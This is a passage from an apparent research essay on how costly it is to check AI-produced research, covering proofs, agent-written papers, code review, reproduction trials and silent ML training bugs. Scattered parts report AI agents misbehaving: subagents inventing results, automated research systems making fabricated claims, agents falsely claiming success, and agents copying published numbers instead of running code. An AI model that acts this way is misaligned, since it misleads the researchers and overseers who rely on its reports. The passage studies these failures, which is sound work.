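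Wang still judges the review to have been far less work than finding the proof from scratch, since the question had been open for nearly 15 years. So the check took longer than the AI's work, but probably much less time than a person would have needed to find the proof. The month spent on the check is calendar time and includes rewriting much of the argument for clarity. The comparison with a person's time is the judgement of Wang, who did the checking and kept no record of the hours.

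The choice of problem also makes checking look faster by comparison. Wang took the question from a collection of open research problems, and a solution to a problem that had been open for more than a decade is bound to take a long time to redo. If a researcher could redo a fine-tuning experiment in a week, it would make no sense to spend a month checking it.

Part of the proof comes with evidence that a computer can check. One program confirms sixteen finite statements in exact arithmetic, including AdaBoost's first 140 updates. A second program repeats the main inequalities in different software, but it follows the same specification, so a mistake in the specification would affect both. A person has to read the rest of the proof and confirm that the sixteen statements are the ones the proof needs. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, describe this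 as a gap between the claim and what the computer checks. In one of their examples, a computer-checked estimate used m+5 derivatives where the original text had m+4. The check was correct, but it confirmed a different statement from the original. They expect the same problem in statistics, where a script can correctly run a different test from the one in the paper.

Whoever produces a result can make it easier to check. After submitting the paper, Wang returned to the proof with two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and reduced the number of training examples the counterexample needs from 10³⁰ to 2,500. They also used a symmetry to halve the number of regions a checker has to examine. The first two weeks of AI work did not include these improvements, so a comparison between the AI's time and the checker's time depends partly on how much the AI does to make its result easy to check.

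### Two projects that experts graded

An open-ended experiment has no such certificate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call *shadow evaluation* to test how well agents do this kind of work. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked people who had written the paper to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the findings because they weren't public.

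They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026, one about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other about detecting when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tables, no longer resemble the data it was designed for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in credits for calling the model, additional computing credits, and web access.

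The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. The reviewers gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data and said the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The TabPFN reviewer, for example, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after a few had failed.

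Kirgis and colleagues write that grading of this depth takes experts days, which is why they studied only two papers. They don't give the hours. The agents needed little human help beyond a bug fix, a deadline extension and a request to rewrite, so the check probably took researchers more hours than producing the papers did, not counting the work of building the test. It took much less time than doing the research by hand, which had taken the reviewers months.

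Other checkers would probably need longer, though, because the reviewers had worked on the same question themselves and already knew the subject and which approaches had failed. In effect, they had done much of the work of a redo before the check started.

Rejecting a paper is also easier than establishing that it is right, because a reviewer can stop at the first fatal flaw but has to go through the whole list of possible problems before relying on the result. In this case Kirgis and colleagues did some of that work separately, by reading the agents' raw model calls and all the code the agents had submitted. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the papers. Five times a subagent, a helper started by the main agent, had invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent had caught it each time.

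Neither check saved any time, because both papers failed and the questions remained unanswered. In OpenAI's formula, w was zero, so review time adds to the time people need to do the research. Two papers are too few to estimate w for agent-run research in general. A further run on the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. The agents did produce a few minor findings that interested the reviewers.

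As with the AdaBoost proof, poor writing made the check harder. The first drafts were so difficult to read that Kirgis and colleagues asked the agents to rewrite them. One reviewer still called the rewritten personas paper "dense and heavily hedged" and found it hard to tell what the agent had done.

### What happened to code review at one company

Software companies have much more experience checking AI's work than research groups do. Developers propose changes to shared code through *pull requests*, which colleagues can inspect before the changes become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they complete within a year.

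The company's records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI tools, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Total output per developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

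The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests, and the company came to rely on automated review.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
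| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

If the 89% holds for early 2025, about 11 of every 100 pull requests then had no human reviewer. By April 2026 there were 310 pull requests for each of those 100, and about 99 of the 310 had no human reviewer. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. People did not get faster at careful review, and it covered a smaller share of the work.

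Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to being merged or closed than other requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also received about 9% more human comments, but did not go through more rounds of revision. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds than code written by people.

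The 20% figure is for elapsed time, so it can't be converted into reviewer hours. A request that waits a day for a busy reviewer and then takes five minutes to review counts as a day. The changes the company labeled may also differ from the others in other ways. He and colleagues therefore show that review became a bottleneck, but not whether reviewing a change took less time than writing it by hand.

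They also don't show how many errors got through. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-authored changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that both measures miss many defects. They would miss a silent bug in an experiment, for example, because developers have no reason to reverse a change that seems to work.

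The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending for AI tools, so its figures may not be typical. Open-source AI projects show a smaller effect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no detectable AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did. This gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few very active contributors probably account for most of it.

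### Rerunning published studies

In the largest trial of people checking research, social scientists randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, usually of three (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*). Each team received a published article with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors, and try up to two further analyses to see whether the findings held up. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with little human oversight.

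The teams without AI reproduced the results 94% of the time, the AI-assisted teams 91% and the AI-led teams 37%. AI-led teams also took longer and found fewer errors. The teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors than the AI-assisted teams, although the two groups reproduced the results at about the same rate. A team can therefore reproduce the published figures and still miss a mistake in the code behind them.

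In the trial by Brodeur and colleagues, a team of three spent at most 21 person-hours checking one article. That is surely less time than the original study took, although the trial didn't measure that. Checking was also narrower than redoing the study, because the teams used the original data and code. AI had not produced the articles, so the trial doesn't show whether checking AI's work takes longer than producing it.

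The trial took place between February and November 2024, and AI systems have improved a lot since then. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial in which five people tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine-learning and social-science papers. They worked alone in 25 sessions and with an agent that used GPT-5.4 in another 25, with a limit of three hours per session. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long on average. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the sessions without the agent reached the limit and none of the sessions with it did. In 19 of the sessions with the agent, it did everything after a person had started it.

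Nadgir and colleagues had no independently confirmed results to compare with, so they could measure speed but not whether the reproductions were correct. In the older trial, which did measure errors, AI-assisted checkers caught a smaller share of them. Nobody knows whether the newer agents save time without also missing more errors.

Writing the code again takes much longer than running existing code. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a human team that spent about 45 hours replicating the tables and a figure from a single 1996 article. The team found the article ambiguous in places, such as how to construct a scale of racism, and risked choosing whichever interpretation matched the published numbers. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), researchers spent at most 40 hours of focused work trying to reproduce each AI paper.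 They also recorded 40 hours when they gave up early because they lacked the hardware, so averaging the recorded times would overstate how long they worked.

The invented case of a 10-hour check and a 40-hour redo is therefore roughly realistic for a study whose data and code are available. But the 40 hours cover only rewriting and running the analysis, so an experiment that needs new data or long training runs would take longer to redo.

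### What peer review leaves unchecked

Leike estimates that a NeurIPS paper takes about 12 hours to review and more than 1,000 to write. But a conference review is not a full check, because NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine the core arguments and does not expect them to verify every line, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. In the invented deception study, a reviewer could follow these instructions carefully and never read any of the 1,000 answers that the grader labelled.

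To test how consistent its decisions are, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, in line with the figure that Leike gives. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted. The two figures agree if each committee accepts about 25 of every 100 papers, because disagreeing on 25 papers then means that each committee accepts 12 or 13 that the other rejects, or about half of its list.

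Researchers have tested reviewers by deliberately putting errors into manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers found. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors, and in which training helped little.

A catch rate of 30% is low but still useful, since the review takes so little time. In the invented case, though, a check with that catch rate left about 23% of the accepted results wrong. A team that wants to build on a result usually needs a better check, and the extra assurance takes more than 12 hours.

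Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a more demanding check, a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code behind 204 randomly chosen papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. The other papers weren't necessarily wrong, since their materials may have been missing or incomplete, but a reader who wanted to check them would often have had to ask for more material first or redo the work.

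### What the studies timed

Of the studies that timed checks, only OpenAI's GDPval has figures for all three times in its formula, and its tasks are professional assignments, not research.

| Study | AI's work | Check | People doing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | About two weeks | More than a month, no hours | Not measured |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Six days | Days, no hours | Months, no hours |
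| He and colleagues | Not measured | Elapsed time only | Not measured |
| Brodeur and colleagues | None | Up to seven hours per team | Not measured |
| Nadgir and colleagues | None | Up to three hours per result | Not measured |
| GDPval | A few minutes | 109 minutes | 404 minutes |

The published cases may also be a biased sample. Wang wrote about a month of checking that ended in a correct proof. A researcher who spends a month checking an AI-generated proof and then finds a fatal error has much less reason to write about it, but that month should also count toward the average. Including such cases would make checking look more time-consuming.

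Researchers could directly measure how much time checking saves by combining the two reproduction trials. They could take a set of experiments, some with known errors, and randomly assign people to check them or redo them from the description. They would record the hours each group spent, how many of the known errors the checkers caught, and how often the redos went wrong. Each redo would take 40 hours or more, which may be why nobody seems to have run such a trial.

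## Why can a careful reader miss a bug in a machine-learning experiment?

In the controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts. Those errors were in the text, but a silent bug is usually in the code, the data or the underlying software, so a report can be clear and consistent but still wrong. Logs help, but the loss curve, which researchers look at most, often looks normal when the program is faulty.

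The *loss* is a number that measures how far a model's predictions are from its training examples. At each step of training, the program calculates the loss on a few examples and works out how a small change to each weight would affect it. Researchers call these effects the *gradient*. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the loss falls smoothly, people usually assume that training is working.

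### Why a faulty program still learns

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which starts at 0 and whose correct value is 3. The loss is (w − 3)² and its gradient is 2(w − 3). At each step the program subtracts a tenth of the gradient from w, which shrinks the gap between w and 3 by 20%. After ten steps, w is about 2.68 and the loss has fallen from 9 to about 0.10.

If a bug halves every gradient, the gap shrinks by 10% per step, and after ten steps w is about 1.95 and the loss 1.09. Training is slower, but w still approaches the correct value of 3, and after 30 steps the loss is below 0.02. In this example, any wrong factor between 0 and 10 eventually brings w to 3, because the program recalculates the gradient at every step, which corrects much of the error. A researcher who saw only the faulty run would see the loss fall from 9 almost to 0.

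A bug in the data can do more harm and still produce a better-looking loss curve. If a faulty script changes the target from 3 to 4, the program minimises (w − 4)² and reaches a loss of zero at w = 4. The loss doesn't show the error because the program calculates it from the same wrong data.

Real models have billions of weights and can recover from much stranger mistakes. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to test training software. In one case, the software swapped the rows and columns of some weight tables when it loaded gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI has released openly. The tables were square, so they still had the right shape and nothing crashed. The loss started at 17.08, compared with 1.48 in a correct run, but it then fell, and the run passed the tests of whether training stays stable over a whole run.

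A reader could have caught this bug from the starting loss, but a report that gave only the final results would leave that number out. A model that gives equal probability to each of N possible next words has a loss of ln N, which is about 12.2 for 200,000 words. A trained model that starts at 17 is doing worse than if it gave every word the same probability.

Other bugs barely affect the loss. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that took three and a half months to train on 384 GPUs. Training programs often *clip* gradients, scaling down any that are too large. For certain layers, each GPU kept its own copy of the weights, and a bug applied the clipping only on the first GPU. The copies should have stayed identical but drifted apart, while the loss and accuracy looked normal. The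 developers noticed after ten days, while investigating a different error, and needed nine more days to merge the copies and limit the damage. When Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model, merging the copies raised the loss by 1% to 5%, and the effect grew as training went on.

### Why nobody knows what the right number is

Programmers normally test software by comparing its output with an answer they know in advance. An *oracle* is a rule for deciding whether an output is right. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, 2026) sort silent bugs in machine-learning libraries into nine types and conclude that eight have no general oracle. To recognise these bugs, a tester has to know what the particular function should return for the particular input.

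One tool uses patterns from old bug reports to look for similar mistakes in related functions. It found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, one of the main libraries for training models, and 74% of them had been there for more than three years. Comparing results from two kinds of processor, a common test, would have exposed only one of the 31.

A whole experiment also has no known correct result to check against, and correct runs differ from each other. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which identical training runs, with the same random seeds, differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points. A bug that lowers accuracy by two points can therefore look like ordinary variation. If a bug had weakened the method in the invented deception experiment and the correct figure was 7%, a reader could not tell from the reported 10%.

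### Where the bugs are

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors whose causes developers had established. The cause was in the user's own code in 32% of them and in the framework, the shared software that organises training, in another 32%. Mathematical operations and hardware accounted for 12% each, and the compiler for 8%. Someone who read every line the experimenters wrote could therefore have found the cause in only about a third of these cases. User code probably causes a larger share of silent errors in general, because 70 of the 88 came from GitHub issue reports, many of them for popular libraries, and people have less reason to report mistakes in their own scripts.

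Wrong scaling is a common result of *distributed training*. Large models don't fit on one GPU, so the framework splits the work across many and must count each partial result exactly once when it combines them. Wen and colleagues found a case in which the framework had already added up the gradient for some weights across eight GPUs and then added it up again, giving those weights eight times their correct gradient. The loss still fell because the other weights were unaffected.

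In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) reproduced 11 known silent bugs in two NVIDIA libraries for distributed training. Their tool detected all 11 and found three new bugs, which NVIDIA confirmed. One of the known bugs made the program look up the wrong internal representations for words. When the team trained versions with and without this bug, the two loss curves took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3%. A reader with only the faulty curve would have had nothing to compare it with.

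Some mistakes are in the formula itself. In reinforcement learning, a program trains a model by scoring its answers. One such method, GRPO, can include a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference version of itself. The program calculates this penalty for each token, or piece of a word, and multiplies it by the ratio of the current model's probability for that token to the reference model's. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source library. Under one setting, the code replaced each token's ratio with the average ratio for the whole answer.

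Suppose, for illustration, that an answer has three tokens with ratios of 0.5, 1 and 3 and penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The correct total is 0.05 + 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.45. The faulty code applies the average ratio, 1.5, to every token and gives 0.15 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.05. The total is 28% too low, the first token's penalty is three times what it should be, and the third token's is half what it should be. But 1.05 doesn't look wrong, and the code looks sensible to anyone who doesn't have the formula at hand. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with DeepSeek's published specification. According to Bajaj, the loss, rewards and benchmark scores of affected runs all looked normal. The case study contains no such runs, though, so it doesn't show how much damage the bug did.

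Bugs in the data often affect which parts of it the model learns from. When a team fine-tunes a model on conversations, a *mask* marks the text that should count towards the loss. Wen and colleagues found that the framework's mask for GLM-5.3-Flash left out the token that ends a reply, so the training never taught the model to stop. The loss fell as usual because the model was still learning everything else. In the deception experiment, a mask that left out the sentences in which the assistant admits what it hasn't done would defeat the purpose of the fine-tuning, but the loss curve would probably look fine.

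Evaluation can go wrong even when training was correct. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, found that an image classifier in timm, a widely used model library, gave different outputs for the same image depending on which other images it was processed with. The code had assigned some information from one image to another. Two researchers could therefore get different scores for the same model if they processed the test images in groups of different sizes.

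Analysis code adds its own mistakes. Gwardys mentions a bug from the programming forum Stack Overflow in which a program calculated accuracy on "broadcast shapes". PyTorch compares two lists item by item if they have the same shape. If one is a column of 500 labels and the other a plain list of 500, it compares every label in one with every label in the other, making 250,000 comparisons. Suppose the deception team tests its grader against human labels on 500 answers, 80% of them honest, and the grader agrees with the humans every time. Its accuracy should be 100%, but the average over the 250,000 comparisons is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A grader that labelled 80% of the answers honest at random would also get exactly 68%. A reader would see a believable figure for a mediocre grader, but it would not show whether the grader works.

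### Results that changed after a fix

Bugs in evaluation code can also make the system under test look better than it is. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) counts how often AI agents doing computer-aided design tasks claim success when the part is wrong. When the researchers reran and regraded all 519 stored attempts, 18 changed from pass to fail and none changed from fail to pass. This exposed 17 false claims of success that the original checks had missed, about a third of the 48 in total. The researchers could correct the count because they had kept every attempt.

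In Otterson (2026), *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, a bug produced a spurious effect. The experiment used *mutation testing*, in which a tool puts small deliberate defects into a program and counts how many the program's tests catch. One AI model wrote the tests. A second model, the critic, received the defects that the tests had missed and wrote more tests to catch them. The experiment tested whether a critic from a different company would catch more defects than a critic that was the same model as the test writer.

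An early analysis reported a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real difference. The calculation uses only the defects that one critic's tests caught and the other's missed. If the critics are equally good, either one is equally likely to have caught each of these defects, so the p-value when the same critic catches all n is 2 × (½)ⁿ. The reported value corresponds to n = 217.

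The cause was a limit on output length, which cut off the more verbose model's replies. The program didn't record this, so that model looked like a worse critic. After Otterson fixed the fault and reran the affected parts, the two critics caught the same number of defects in three of the four programs on which they could be compared. In the fourth, the other company's critic caught all 22 defects and the same-model critic caught 17. Each critic also missed one defect in another program. If it was the same defect, the critics disagreed on only five defects, and the p-value is 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625. That is above the 0.05 threshold Otterson had set before the experiment, so the result was no longer statistically significant.

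Otterson had taken more precautions than most researchers do. Otterson published the hypotheses and success criteria before the paid runs began, and used a program to decide whether each test caught a defect, so no AI model judged another's work. Otterson also found several earlier faults, and spent more on runs that had to be discarded than on runs that counted. Even so, no automated check caught the problem with the output limit. A critical review of the completed analysis found it after all the runs had finished.

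Another review, this time of the manuscript, found that each critic had started from a different first set of tests, so luck in that set could favour one of them. A reader can find this kind of flaw because it appears in the description of the method. The output limit was a property of the software, and someone who didn't know about it would have left it out of the description. Otterson then ran a second experiment with both critics starting from identical tests. The other company's critic caught about 18 percentage points more of the surviving defects, with a 95% interval from 4 to 35. One of the repeats accounts for most of that gap, and Otterson treats the finding as a pilot result. There may be a real difference after all, but the first analysis was no evidence for it.

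### How many bugs the detectors catch

No tool can determine what the final result of an experiment should be. Tools that find silent bugs instead check smaller facts that must hold if the program is correct, for example that two copies of the same weights stay equal.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built TrainCheck, which derives such rules from working example programs and then checks new training runs for violations. In a test on 20 real silent errors, it caught 18 within one training step of the fault. Detectors that monitored loss and accuracy caught two, both extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning. TrainCheck missed an error that ended training too early, because the steps that did run were correct, and another in the code that saves the model. Its false alarm rate was below 2% when the rules came from five or six example programs.

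TTrace runs one training step on a single GPU and the same step on many, then compares the intermediate results. Small differences are normal because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. To find out how large these differences should be, TTrace runs the single-GPU version again with tiny random changes to its input. In the cases that Jiang, Fu and colleagues plotted, the errors from bugs were about 100 times larger than the rounding errors. TTrace needed 54 seconds for the bug that took more than six hours to show up in the loss curve.

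Gwardys's tool, torchtest2, needs only a model and one small batch of data, and takes about a second. It checks, for example, that every weight receives a gradient and that the output for one example doesn't depend on the other examples. Gwardys planted bugs in 191 models that hadn't been used to develop the tool, and the tool caught 78% of the bugs. A popular test, which checks that a model can memorize a single batch, caught 22%. It misses most bugs because, as in the one-weight example, a faulty program can usually still lower its loss.

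The results on real bugs are less encouraging. TrainCheck's developers released 18 of their 20 errors, and Gwardys judged that torchtest2 could not catch 15 of them. It also could not catch six of nine silent bugs from Stack Overflow, so it could catch only 6 of the 27, or 22%. Gwardys concludes that most real silent bugs are in the code around the model, such as the training loop, the data processing and the framework. Tools that check more of this code also need more input.

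| Method | What it compares the program with | What it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Watching loss and accuracy | Expected patterns in the run's own curves | 2 of 20 real silent errors |
| TrainCheck | Rules from similar programs that work | 18 of 20 real silent errors |
| TTrace | A trusted version on one GPU | 11 of 11 known bugs, and 3 new ones |
| torchtest2 | General rules about models | 78% of planted bugs, but only 6 of 27 real ones were within reach |
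| Plumbline | Mainly the official release of the model | 61 problems, 32 of them silent, out of an unknown total |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because each team used different bugs. The rates for real bugs are probably also too high, since a collection of known bugs leaves out any that nobody has noticed. Plumbline avoids this problem by looking for new bugs in current software, but nobody knows how many it missed. Its results confirm that the loss curve reveals little, since checks that compared one part of training with a reference were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems, and full training runs were the first to find only one.

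These differences determine how long a check can take and still be worthwhile. In the invented case, 70% of results are right and a redo takes 40 hours. By the break-even condition, a check that catches 10% of errors, as the loss and accuracy monitors did, can take at most 2.8 hours. A check that catches 90%, as TrainCheck did, can take up to 25 hours. These limits would hold only if silent training errors were the only thing wrong with the results. TrainCheck would not detect a grader that passes hedged lies as honest, or a script that averages the wrong table.

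After someone notices a fault, finding its cause can also take a long time. On one company's training platform, diagnosing a serious training failure took 34.7 hours on average, according to a study that Wen and colleagues cite. That is close to the 40 hours needed to redo the whole experiment in the invented case. Wen and colleagues reduce this time by testing possible causes on small pieces of the program. They found the cause of a crash that occurred on eight machines with a single test that used about half a machine-hour.

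A quick check of this kind needs a trustworthy reference. Plumbline could not check the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash because the model had no independent implementation in the form the check needs. TrainCheck has a similar limit. One of the errors occurred in a feature that only one of 15 tutorial programs for a popular framework used, so randomly chosen examples rarely supplied the rule that would catch it. Similarly, a team that invents a training method has references for its borrowed code, which is quick to check, but none for its new code, on which the result depends most. A checker can create a reference by reimplementing the method, but that can take nearly as long as redoing the experiment.

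## What does rerunning an experiment show that reading it cannot?

Rerunning an experiment gives the checker a second number to compare with the reported one, which bug detectors such as TrainCheck can't provide. The invented deception study reported a 10% deception rate after fine-tuning, and a checker can get this second number in four ways. The table lists five possible faults and the kind of repetition that would expose each. It assumes that the checker keeps the original prompts and grader, and that the ablation covers only the changed version of the method.

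| What is wrong with the 10% | Same code, same seed | New seeds | Ablation | Reimplementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team invented or miscopied it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The team had a lucky seed | No | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Any further training would have lowered the rate | No | No | Yes | No |
| A script counts blank answers as honest | No | No | No | Yes |
| The grader passes hedged lies as honest | No | No | No | No |

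### Running the same code

Rerunning the code exposes reported numbers that no run produced, which readers often miss. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave six automated research systems the specifications of eight award-winning papers from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. An automated review accepted 10 of the resulting manuscripts. Human experts then read those 10 and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations. The systems used older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the rate may be different now.

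One of the six systems, CycleResearcher, doesn't run experiments, so any new results in its papers could not have come from an experiment. Yet the experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their evaluations of those papers, the lowest share for any system that got a paper accepted. Some of the papers may have argued a position without reporting results. Asking for the code would have quickly shown whether any reported results came from an experiment.

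AI agents can now do many of these reruns. In CORE-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper, gets the code to work and answers questions about its output. The best agent at the time scored 19% on the hardest version, according to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 27% for GPT-5, at about $32 for all 45 papers. On a corrected version with 39 tasks, Nadgir and colleagues measured 100% for the best agent and 97.4% for each of the next four.

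Better models account for only part of this rise. Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer that an agent could read from an existing file without running anything. Scores also depend heavily on the software that connects the model to its tools. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with OpenAI's coding software and 51.3% with the software that CORE-Bench's developers built.

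The agents also did well in other fields. On 19 new tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, 12 combinations of model and settings scored between 84% and 100%. Alizadeh and colleagues tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 social science papers. Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.6, got 93% of the tasks right, and Codex, with GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers, and Codex did so for 36%.

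These scores measure the agents' performance, and they overstate how often published results can be regenerated because the developers mostly chose code they knew worked. Apart from ten tasks with missing materials, Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that were identical in three manual runs. The rate can be much lower for papers chosen without this filter. For example, the study of *Science* papers reproduced 26% of them.

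An agent that can see the published result may also copy it instead of running the code. In the ten tasks with missing materials, the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. Both agents always recognised this when they had only the files. When Alizadeh and colleagues also gave them the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because they tended to take the expected number from the text. An agent in Nadgir and colleagues' tests found its data folder empty, searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experimental condition. A checker can prevent some of this by hiding the published numbers until the rerun has finished.

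### Why the same code gives different numbers

Even an honest rerun often gives a slightly different result, because rounding makes a total depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

These small differences can change the text a language model writes. At *temperature 0*, a model always picks the most probable next token, so it should give the same answer to the same prompt every time. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens,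 New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Even without random sampling, a language model can give different outputs for the same prompt. According to Horace He, the main cause is that servers process requests from several users together in a *batch*, whose size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order of the additions, and therefore how the results are rounded. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation. The many processors in a GPU may also finish in a different order each time, but He showed that this isn't the main cause, since a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result. *DiFR* (2025) reports that other users' requests can also affect *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, by changing which sub-networks process a token.

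He rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. This made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. To repeat the answers exactly, a checker also needs the same model, software and type of GPU as the original team.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much these differences affect test scores. They ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups that differed in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or almost three problems. On a set of 500 maths problems, it was about 1 point. With 32-bit numbers instead of a 16-bit format, the standard deviation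 fell to zero on AIME and 0.12 points on the larger set.

The deception study also has 500 prompts. If its scores vary about as much, a checker who runs the team's fine-tuned model on other hardware and measures 11% has no reason to suspect an error, but a result of 15% would need an explanation. If the checker also repeats the training, the differences can be larger.

If the deception team used a *hosted* grader, a model that a company runs on its own servers, the company may later replace or withdraw it. Nobody outside the company could then repeat the grading exactly. The checker would have to use another grader, and a different result could come from the new grader or from a mistake in the original. If the team saved the 1,000 answers, the checker can at least read them.

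### New seeds

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several language models to reason in Greek. For weeks they compared training recipes and tried to explain the differences in their scores. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had been interpreting, and the third run invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

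The usual error bar doesn't include this variation. For their 1,000 test questions it was about ±3.4 points, which covers only the choice of questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated how many seeds they would need to compare two recipes:

seeds per recipe ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds, estimated at 4.4 points, and Δ is the difference they want to detect. The two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. They would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They did not have the resources to run that many in either case.

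Suppose deception rates vary as much between seeds, and a checker wants to compare the fine-tune on honest conversations with a control fine-tune on ordinary ones. Detecting a 10-point difference takes five seeds per fine-tune, or 100 machine-hours, which is ten times the computing of the original run. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 17 seeds per fine-tune, or 340 machine-hours. But three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, the standard deviation between seeds. Its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the checker might need anywhere from 2 to about 160 seeds per fine-tune to detect the 10-point difference.

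Large effects take far fewer runs to establish. Before fine-tuning, the model in the seed test never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts, and afterwards it did so almost every time with all three seeds. A single run is probably enough to show a change of that size.

Some safety results depend on the random seed. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave harmfully in unrelated conversations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the effect replicated in GPT-4o but appeared consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. A checker who tried one seed on one of the other ten could have concluded either that the effect was present or that it was absent.

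A new seed doesn't always change everything random in a run. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled the model's starting weights but not the order of the training examples, so all three runs of each configuration used the same order. The reported spread across runs is therefore probably too small. A reader who saw only "three seeds" would not know that the order was fixed.

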